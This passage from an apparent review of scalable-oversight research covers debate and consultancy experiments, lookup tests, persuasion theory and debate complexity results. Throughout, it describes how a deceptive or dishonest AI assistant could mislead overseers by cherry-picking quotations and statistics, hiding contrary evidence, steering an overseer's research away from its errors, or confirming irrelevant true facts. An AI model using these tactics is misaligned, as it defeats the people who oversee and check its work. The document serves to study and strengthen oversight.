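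The documents in this experiment were short. The researchers hid the publishers' names but told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants then judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. A deceptive assistant could exploit that habit by selecting passages full of statistics.

### Knowledge that the assistant lacks

People sometimes outperform an assistant without consulting primary evidence, because they already know something it does not. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI system answered difficult questions better than either the system alone or people working without it. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the system.

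In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation. On factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.60 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. This is what one would expect if people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's.

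This strategy can beat both the person and the AI working alone, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. The person knows the answers to 30 and guesses the other 70, so they get about 65 right. The AI is right on 70% of each group, so it gets 70 right. If the person answers the 30 they know and accepts the AI's answers on the rest, the total is 30 + 49 = 79, even though they haven't caught any of the AI's errors on the other 70. Now suppose a better AI also knows those 30 answers and gets 63 of the others right. It scores 93 alone, and the same strategy also gives 93.

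*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, attributes the earlier success to knowledge that the judges probably had and the model lacked. This advantage shrinks as models learn more. The number of messages is only indirect evidence, since people may also have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a reading task where participants had too little time to read the whole story. These participants could not have known the answers beforehand, so their success with the AI must have another explanation.

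Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people on subjects that few of them knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The participants had no outside sources to check. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, significantly below the 75% accuracy of the AI's initial answers.

Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would typically have moved to about 74% with these arguments, compared with about 83% without them. Average accuracy did not significantly improve, but participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs confirmation.

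Raters who saw two opposing reports in the experiment by Jain and colleagues also did not significantly overrely on the assistant, but they made too little use of correct information, and their average accuracy was the lowest of the ten groups. This may be partly because the two reports contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and because the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. Opposing arguments therefore seem to make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but in these experiments they did not reliably lead people to the right one.

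When participants in the conversation experiment overruled a wrong initial answer, the AI's inconsistency often helped them. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 such cases. In 20, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined useful information from several responses, or both. An assistant that gave consistent answers would give an overseer fewer such clues, so primary evidence would matter more.

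### Research after seeing the answer

Access to outside sources did not solve the problem in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They recruited 106 freelance workers and gave each 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Participants first gave their own opinion, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which the researchers described as usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI systems. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

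GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants finished at 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, a difference that was not significant. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer as they did with 20 minutes of research. The guided group did slightly worse in the first wave of participants but not in the second, which had clearer instructions and a bonus for each correct answer.

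When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits an existing belief. But participants became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so research still improved their probability estimates on average.

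Finding no contradiction can be a sound reason for more confidence, if a wrong answer would probably have produced one. But a person who weighs evidence correctly should not, on average, become more confident in answers that are wrong. On seeing evidence *e*, such a person adds ln[P(*e* | right) / P(*e* | wrong)] to the log odds that the answer is right. Averaged over the evidence that turns up when the answer is wrong, the change is

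Σ P(*e* | wrong) ln[P(*e* | right) / P(*e* | wrong)] ≤ 0.

The participants moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that they read too much into supporting details or into an unsuccessful search. But the result comes from only 12 questions that the AI answered incorrectly, and the web pages on those subjects may have been unusually misleading or hard to understand.

The AI's guidance was a poor remedy partly because most of it missed the errors. Experts reviewed the six research questions for each of the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Overseers who followed the guidance looked up what the assistant suggested instead of choosing for themselves. An honest assistant that overlooked a point in its answer will tend to overlook it again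 in its guidance, and a deceptive one could steer the overseer away from it.

Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the questions without an AI answer. These ten averaged 73%, the same as the guided group, and two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

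Research done before seeing the AI's answer could be more useful for oversight, even if average accuracy is the same. People who have not seen the answer cannot be influenced by it, so if they reach a different conclusion, that suggests that either they or the AI made a mistake. If the ten people's errors had been independent of GPT-4's, they would have correctly answered about 73% of the questions it got wrong. The real figure would be lower if the same questions were difficult for both.

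## Are quotations and a few lookups enough when someone is arguing for a false answer?

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 made ordinary mistakes and was not told to hide the evidence against them. A deceptive assistant would choose its evidence to protect a false answer. Researchers who simulate such an assistant usually show the judge only selected excerpts or allow only a few questions about the source.

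### Short quotations from a film review

In 2020, the research organisation Ought published an early test of this kind, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a film review and wrote a claim about it whose probability of being true was either 90% or more, or 10% or less. The employee then built a case for the claim from smaller claims and quotations, even if the claim was false. Another person who had read the review added quotations that undermined each step. Ought called the result a claim tree.

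The judges had not read the review, and each was meant to see only one step of a tree. At depth 0, they saw just the claim. At depth 1, they saw up to 200 characters each of supporting and rebuttal quotations. At depth 2, some judges assessed whether quotations supported a smaller claim, while others assessed whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. A tree passed only if every step passed. Ought's main analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

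| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: claim only | 8% | None | 55% |
| 1: claim and quotations | 36% | Two | 65% |
| 2: smaller claims and quotations | 42% | One | 69% |

These figures are too favourable, because Ought chose a separate passing threshold for each depth after seeing the data. For example, at depth 0, where participants had to guess from the claim alone, they were right on only 20 of 51 trees, but a threshold that rejected almost everything gave an accuracy of 55%. At depth 2, other settings that Ought tried gave accuracies from 55% to 67%. The data also do not show a reliable difference between depths 1 and 2.

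Using one fixed threshold, Ought examined nine false claims that had passed at depth 2. In eight of them, judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the political statement was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Because the opponent could reply only with quotations from the review, there was no way to point out this gap in the argument.

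Some quotations were also misleading without their context. One false claim, that a film "features a group of high-school activists", was supported by two genuine quotations from a review. In them, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who saw only these could reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Several remarks in the review make this clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate, but they were hard to condense into a short rebuttal.

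In the cases Ought describes, the false claim looks more than 60% likely given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The odds therefore fall from at least 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the rest of the review shifts them by a factor of at least 13.5. A rebuttal would have to shift the odds as much in 200 characters, although the relevant context might be spread over a 5,000-character review. In the supplier's file, the brakes might be described as "satisfactory" in a letter, while test results scattered over the next thirty pages show that they were not.

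The same employee wrote each claim and the tree supporting it, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the test is weak evidence of how often quotations mislead people in general. It does show that checking a quotation's wording cannot catch missing support or missing context.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Later experiments used longer sources and let the two sides respond to each other. Most took their questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set described earlier, which has many science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Judges chose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

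In the earliest of these studies, judges could open the whole story but had little time to read it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave them 90 seconds with the story, along with a short argument and up to three quotations for each answer. The same team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgment.

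In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges saw only the debaters' arguments and certified quotations, never the story itself. Judges could continue for as many rounds as they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems and limited the transcript to 900 words over three rounds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used AI systems as both debaters and judges, and added two more sets of questions about a hidden text.

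| Experiment | What the judge could read | Limit | Debate | Consultancy | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Whole story, quotations and arguments | 90 seconds | 68–72%, depending on question type | Not tested | Not tested without a time limit |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Whole story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | Five minutes per judgment | 72% correct, 21% wrong, 7% abstained | Not tested | Not tested without a time limit |
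| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and quotations, averaging 3.5% of the story in debate and 5.8% in consultancy | Penalty for each extra round | 84% | 74% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Arguments and verified quotations | 900 words, three rounds | 88% | 78% | 89% (readers in an earlier study) |
| Khan and colleagues, strongest AI judge | Arguments and verified quotations | 900 words, three rounds | 76% | 54% | 92.5% |
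| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Arguments and verified quotations | 150 words per turn, three rounds | Above consultancy, though no better than having no text for the weakest judge | Below debate | Best for every judge |

Khan and colleagues' human judges scored almost as high after a debate as the 89% recorded for people who read the whole story, but that figure is probably too low for the questions the judges answered. It comes from other readers answering a broader set of questions, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly. They therefore expected people with the full text to score above 89%. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling for their own questions at about 92.5%. By that estimate, judges of a debate made roughly twice as many mistakes as careful readers would have, after seeing about one character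 in 29 of the story.

Quotations seem to have contributed more than arguments. In the 90-second experiment, people were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone and 72–74% when they also had the quotations. Adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. In the five-minute version, judges with quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% after reading both rounds of arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in an AI judge, which was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, whose free text gave the dishonest side more room to lie.

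Opposition can still help, because an opponent has a reason to find the right quotation. In the consultancies of Michael and colleagues, judges saw more of the story than they did in debates but were less accurate. Their most common mistake, accounting for 52% of errors, was failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The corresponding figure for Khan and colleagues was 74%.

Judges in consultancy could ask questions, but only the consultant could answer them, so the questions did not work as lookups. A dishonest consultant could quote passages that seemed to support the false answer and avoid those that refuted it. As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The manager faces the same difficulty when asking the assistant, "Is there anything in the file against renewal?" If the assistant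 answers "no", the manager needs to check that claim too.

### Confident mistakes

Accuracy leaves out how sure judges were, and this matters when an overseer uses confidence to decide whether to investigate further. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who learned nothing and gave each answer 50% at the start would score −1. The average after human debates was −0.89. After human consultancies it was −1.24, so the average judge would have scored better by refusing to take a side, even though judges chose the right answer 74% of the time.

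Overconfidence can produce this result. Suppose a judge always finishes 95% sure but is right 74% of the time. The judge loses 0.07 points when right and 4.3 when wrong, so the average score is about −1.18 before any penalty for extra rounds. Quotations from a consultant gave judges information about the story, but also made them too confident in some false answers. An overseer who investigates only when unsure will miss those errors.

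Khan and colleagues traced 67% of debate judges' wrong verdicts partly to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, and 26% partly to answers that were hard to demonstrate with quotations. More skilful debaters could choose better quotations. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reported that an AI judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during a training project that rewarded debaters for winning, although the dishonest debater also became more effective. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate when debaters were stronger, even when each side spoke only once.

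Skill helps less when the evidence doesn't fit into a quotation, as with the film reviewer's scattered remarks about the activists. Verification software can't solve this either, because it confirms only that the quoted words appear in the source. These experiments used questions with a definite answer in one short text, which both debaters had read in full. An opponent who has read only part of a 200-page file may not know that it contains a decisive letter.

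### Recent debates without a hidden story

Experiments since 2025 have moved to questions on which judges already have opinions or can see the material themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued for one answer (consultancy) or, as two debaters, for both (debate), citing sources the researchers had supplied. Each session took about 11 minutes. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

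The following figures show only a small change in consultancy because they combine two large, opposite changes, one for consultants who agreed with the judge's first opinion and one for consultants who disagreed.

| Consultant's position | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| False (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

Judges did much worse with a consultant arguing for the false answer than they had on their own. Only 49.3% of those who began with the right answer kept it after the consultant argued against it. References did not prevent this, though the experiment does not show whether studying the sources in full would have.

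An opponent can also fail to help when the judge can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges that were given programming or logic problems together with another model's solution. In consultancy, that model defended its solution. In debate, a second model said whether it agreed and why. Debate raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and had no effect in the other two.

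In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a judge could test a program on an input that the critic claimed would break it. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once they had the critic's view, which they treated as testimony to summarise. With only five pairings, the researchers could not fully separate these causes from general differences in ability.

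Carro and colleagues, whose debates had no source text, also found mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. The same kind of debate had helped their human judges, so a result for one kind of judge is weak evidence about another.

### A few questions about a hidden text

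In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters controlled which passages the judge saw. Lookups would remove that control, but they did not help when a researcher tested a limited form of them with AI judges in April 2026.

The researcher used an AI system to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, read the relevant description and debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge, which was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B model, read the debate but not the description. It could then ask a third copy of the 70B model whether the description supported particular claims from the debate, and the copy could reply only "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

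The table shows how often the judge sided with the dishonest debater. Each figure comes from 318 debates except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Questions allowed | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

With one question, the stronger judge made 28 mistakes instead of 6, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the weaker judge was harmed is less clear. If the 318 debates are treated as independent, its mistakes increased by more than chance would easily produce only with two questions. Even that result is less certain than it appears, because there were three debates on each question and so they were not fully independent.

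The result for 20 questions is encouraging but rests on very little data. If the stronger judge's true error rate had stayed at 1.9%, it would have made no mistakes in 39 debates about 47% of the time. Even with a true error rate of 5.3%, the figure for five questions, it would have made none about 12% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show that 20 questions are better than none. An improvement would not be surprising, though, since 20 well-chosen questions could cover most of the important facts on one page.

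The researcher read debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but incorrectly when it asked them. About 60% of the stronger judge's reversals followed a wrong or misleading answer. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether it was disputed. The answering model should have replied "not addressed", but it said "no", which made the honest debater's mostly true statement look like a lie.

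About 80% of the weaker judge's reversals followed an accurate answer about something irrelevant. The judge picked a true statement by the dishonest debater, had it confirmed, and concluded that this debater had the better case. For example, one question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The dishonest debater could say that the country lost its supply of tin, and the text would confirm it. But the country may still have become stronger, because losing the tin forced it to develop an iron industry that soon produced more than its bronze industry ever had.

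Confirming a fact doesn't help the judge choose between two answers if the fact is equally likely under both. If the country lost its tin whichever answer is right, even a perfectly reliable check of that detail should not make the judge more confident in either answer. But the judge took the true detail as evidence that the speaker's conclusion was right.

The judge in this test saw only another model's answer about the text, whereas a person who opened the file and read the passage about the penalty would have seen at once what it did and did not include. But confirming an irrelevant detail could mislead a person just as easily. For example, a manager who confirms the summary's claim that the supplier opened a new warehouse in May has learned almost nothing about whether the supplier's brakes are safe.

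### When a little access is worse than none

An ideal reasoner could not, on average, do worse by receiving extra information, because they could always ignore it. Real judges can. Suppose a share *a* of their verdicts would be right without access. If access corrects a share *h* of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share *r* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*h* − *ar*,

so access helps only if *h*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

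The stronger judge in the lookup test was right in 312 of 318 debates without asking anything. To improve on that, lookups would have had to correct wrong verdicts at more than 52 times the rate at which they made right ones wrong. Allowing one question made at least 22 right verdicts wrong, and there were only six wrong ones to correct. This result partly reflects the judge's high starting accuracy, which an honest and equally capable opponent made possible. An overseer with one assistant and no opponent would probably start with lower accuracy and have more to gain from lookups.

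The formula also explains the result of Rahman and colleagues. Across all their consultancies, people corrected about 46% of their wrong first answers and abandoned about 31% of their right ones, a ratio of 1.5. Since 61.4% of first answers were right, they needed a ratio of 1.6 to break even, and average accuracy fell slightly. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study started with no useful knowledge of the stories, so a ratio above 1 was enough to beat guessing. Even against dishonest consultants, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

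A little access to the evidence is therefore most likely to do harm when the overseer already has good grounds for the right answer and gives too much weight to one new fact. A dishonest assistant can encourage this by supplying true facts that fit its conclusion. The activists example shows that even someone with no prior opinion can be misled. The judges' median estimate for claims they saw without evidence was 50%, and in such cases, as Ought describes them, a genuine quotation raises the estimate for a false claim above 60%.

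The reliability of the check matters too. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In the lookup test, the answering model also rejected true claims, which hurt the honest side. An organisation that lets staff check a file through a second AI system would need to measure how often that system accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones before assuming it makes decisions safer.

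A manager with time for only a few lookups benefits most from those whose results would differ depending on whether renewal is right. Opening the page cited for the summary's delivery figure can expose a distortion, but opening the latest safety inspection, which the summary never mentions, could reverse the decision. To look for the inspection, the manager has to think of checking safety, and neither a verified quotation nor a correct answer about deliveries would prompt that.

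## How little can an overseer read in principle?

A manager with time for one lookup has to decide what to check and what result would be good enough. Economists and computer scientists have worked out the best answers for simplified cases in which everyone acts as cleverly as they can. Their results set a lower limit on how much an overseer must read and show when that limit is small.

### One check on two facts

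In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analysed a speaker who knows two facts and wants a listener to accept a request. The listener wants to accept only good requests but can check just one fact. For example, an employer wants to hire a worker whose average performance in two earlier jobs was high enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers.

Suppose each of the two facts is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a request is good if the numbers add up to at least 1. The possible cases fill a square of area 1, and the good requests lie on or above the diagonal where the numbers add up to exactly 1. The listener's error rate is the area of the region where the decision is wrong.

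A listener who ignores the speaker can check the first number and accept if it is at least 1/2. The listener decides wrongly when the first number is at least 1/2 but the second is too small, or when the first is below 1/2 but the second is large enough to make up for it. Each kind of error covers a right triangle with legs of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8, so the total error rate is 1/4.

The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which number to show, and accepting only if that number is at least 2/3. The listener then wrongly rejects a good request if both numbers are below 2/3, and wrongly accepts a bad one if either number is at least 2/3. These errors form three triangles with perpendicular sides of length 1/3. Each has an area of 1/18, so the error rate is 3/18, or 1/6.

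The improvement depends on the higher bar. If the speaker must show a number of at least *t*, where *t* is 1/2 or more, the error rate is

*E*(*t*) = ½(2*t* − 1)² + (1 − *t*)².

The first term counts good requests refused and the second counts bad requests accepted. The derivative, 6*t* − 4, is zero at *t* = 2/3. At *t* = 1/2, the error rate is 1/4, no better than ignoring the speaker.

| Rule | Bad requests accepted | Good requests refused | Total error |
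|---|---|---|---|
| Check the first number, accept at 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Speaker reports both numbers, listener checks one at random and accepts if the report was true | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Speaker shows a number of at least 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Speaker shows a number of at least 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |

Glazer and Rubinstein also proved that no rule has an error rate below 1/6. Their proof uses trios of cases, such as the good case (0.6, 0.6) and the bad cases (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). A speaker with a bad case can say exactly what a speaker with the good case would say. If the listener then checks the first number, (0.6, 0.3) looks the same as the good case. If the listener checks the second, (0.3, 0.6) looks the same as the good case. Any rule therefore decides at least one of the three cases wrongly or, if it involves chance, has error probabilities that add up to at least 1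 across the three. The square contains enough separate trios like this to force an error rate of at least 1/6.

For any problem with two facts, one check is enough to keep the error rate at or below 1/3. If a share *δ* of requests is good, refusing everything gives an error rate of *δ*, while checking one fact at random gives an error rate of at most (1 − *δ*)/2. The smaller of these two rates is never above 1/3.

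The model assumes that the listener knows which two facts matter. If the speaker could choose from 20 such numbers, at least one would reach 2/3 in 99.97% of cases, so showing it would prove almost nothing. An assistant that picks its best evidence from 200 pages has even more choice. Before reading the summary, the manager can limit this choice by deciding which few facts the assistant must document and how strong each must be.

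### Does it matter who chooses the check?

In theory, the listener can do equally well whether the speaker or the listener chooses the fact to check. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested this with 192 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a speaker saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a listener what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The listener saw one card before accepting or rejecting the hand, and earned money for a correct decision. The speaker earned money whenever the listener accepted.

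The sender chose which card to reveal in one version, and the receiver chose in the other. The last two rows combine the study's figures for hands with and without a high card.

| | Sender chose | Receiver chose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Bad hands with a card of 7 or more: accepted | 67.9% | 44.0% |
| Bad hands without such a card: accepted | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| All bad hands: accepted | 28% | 29% |
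| All good hands: accepted | 83% | 87% |

The difference in correct decisions was not significant (*p* = 0.641), but the two versions led to different mistakes. Senders revealed their higher card 96% of the time, so receivers often accepted a bad hand with one high card. When receivers chose which card to check, they picked the one with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time. They caught more bad hands with one high card but accepted more hands in which both cards were weak. An overseer who mainly worries that one strong fact will hide a serious weakness therefore has a reason to choose what to check, even if the average result is the same.

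Receivers could have used their control better. Given how senders actually behaved, the best simple rule was to check the card with the higher claimed value and accept only if the sender claimed a good hand, the claim about the checked card was true and the card was at least 7. This rule would have been correct 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the best simple rule when the sender chose the card. Senders might have behaved differently if receivers had followed these rules.

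Each version had only eight independent groups of players, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from choosing the card. In an expanded version with 540 people and the same title, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) added games with no evidence and a second definition of a good hand. Receivers earned significantly more when they saw a card, but it again made no significant difference who chose it.

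### One false step in a million

An honest opponent can reduce the necessary reading much further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest side does. The judge may read bits from both the source and the debate transcript.

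Their method works on any calculation made up of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An "and" gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The debate has three steps:

1. One debater writes down the output of every gate, ending with the answer.
2. The other debater accepts the calculation or gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, the gate's two inputs and its claimed output, and checks whether they fit.

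If the source bits are right, a wrong answer means that at least one gate doesn't follow from its inputs, and an honest opponent can point to one. If the calculation is correct, a dishonest opponent has no faulty gate to point to.

Identifying one gate among *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads at most

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a calculation with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates, the judge needs to read 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If the number of gates doubles, the judge reads only one more bit, although the debater has to write out twice as many steps.

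Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every problem that efficient debate can decide. A debate is efficient if the transcript's length and the judge's work grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, *n*. One debater writes out the calculation the judge would otherwise have to do after reading the whole transcript, and the other points to a mistake in it. If that calculation has *n*ᶜ gates, the judge reads at most *c* log₂(*n*) + 3 bits. This is O(log *n*), meaning that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

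The class includes every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, even if solving it directly would take an impractically long time. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input regardless of the problem's complexity, but this is close to the minimum for a problem in which every input bit can matter. If the judge's calculation had *n*² gates, for example, the method would need about 43 queries.

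A judge of real work would read a short statement instead of a single bit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large code change, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on an external library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the whole change.

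### Reading little while having access to everything

The logarithmic result relies on four assumptions:

- One debater is honest and able to find the error.
- The argument consists of steps that the judge can check one at a time.
- The judge makes no mistakes in checking a step.
- The judge can read any bit of the source and will see its true value.

People and current AI systems fall short of these conditions. Even a rare mistake by the judge could do great damage, because the verdict rests on one step and a dishonest opponent can choose the step the judge is most likely to misread. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading. The experiments with real judges described earlier do not settle this, because their debaters did not write out every step for checking.

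The access condition is the easiest to overlook. In the example with a million gates, the judge reads only 23 bits but does not know beforehand which ones, so all of them must be available. Suppose the manager may open any page of the supplier's file except page 143, the only page that shows whether the brakes are sound. If one debater says they are and the other says they are not, the manager is in the same position as the AI judge that saw an answer without its sources, and can do no better than chance.

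The judge must be able to reach every source bit that could affect the answer, which also sets a lower limit on how much the judge must read. Each bit read can at most double the number of places where the judge might look next, so a judge who reads *ℓ* bits can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* different places over all possible debates. If all *n* source bits could affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits.

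These results therefore do not justify giving overseers only a summary and a folder of excerpts. The manager may need to open just one page, but every page must be available, and the manager must get that page from a source other than the debaters. An AI system that answers questions about the file is a poor substitute if some of its answers are wrong, as they were in the lookup test.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

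An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, after it arose in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors.

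A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one range does, but not which one. The opponent picks a range, and the dishonest debater divides it into ten again. An opponent who guesses each time has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the range with the factor in all six of the first six rounds. The logarithmic result avoids this problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so could find the factor themselves.

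*Prover-estimator debate* removes the need to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims to debate further and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. This repeats until the judge can check a claim directly. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it is right about the direction.

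In the prime example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten assertions is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a true one, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another division into ten, the error is typically one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little from the estimator not knowing which assertion is false, and the estimator has correctly rejected the main claim.

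However, an honest prover can lose even with a correct argument. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can claim that one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which. The conclusion would then be false, though each step would still be 99% likely to be true. Whichever step the judge checks, the estimator is off by only one percentage point. To prevent this, the honest prover needs a *stable* argument, in which changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*, for some modest number *ρ*. In the 100-step argument, *ρ* is 100.

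The method rejects unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. Its guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof allows the estimator's computing power to grow with 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each split. For ten claims this factor is about a billion, so the method is practical only for small splits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the work in 2025 and later corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

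### The cost of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. The first debater splits a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random for further debate. The opponent has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

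For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. If the debater says 66 papers support the claim but in fact no more than 49 do, at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. An overseer who reads one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed paper. If the debater says only 50 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and an overseer who reads one of the 50 at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

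The general method gives each smaller claim a weight, *tᵢ*. Every set of smaller claims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The weights are chosen to make their sum as small as possible, and that sum is the argument's sensitivity, *ρ*. The opponent draws claim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. If the conclusion is false, the false claims form one of these sets, so the chance of drawing a false claim is at least 1/*ρ*. In the example, *ρ* is 66/17 (about 4) when the debater cites 66 papers, and 50 when the debater cites 50 papers.

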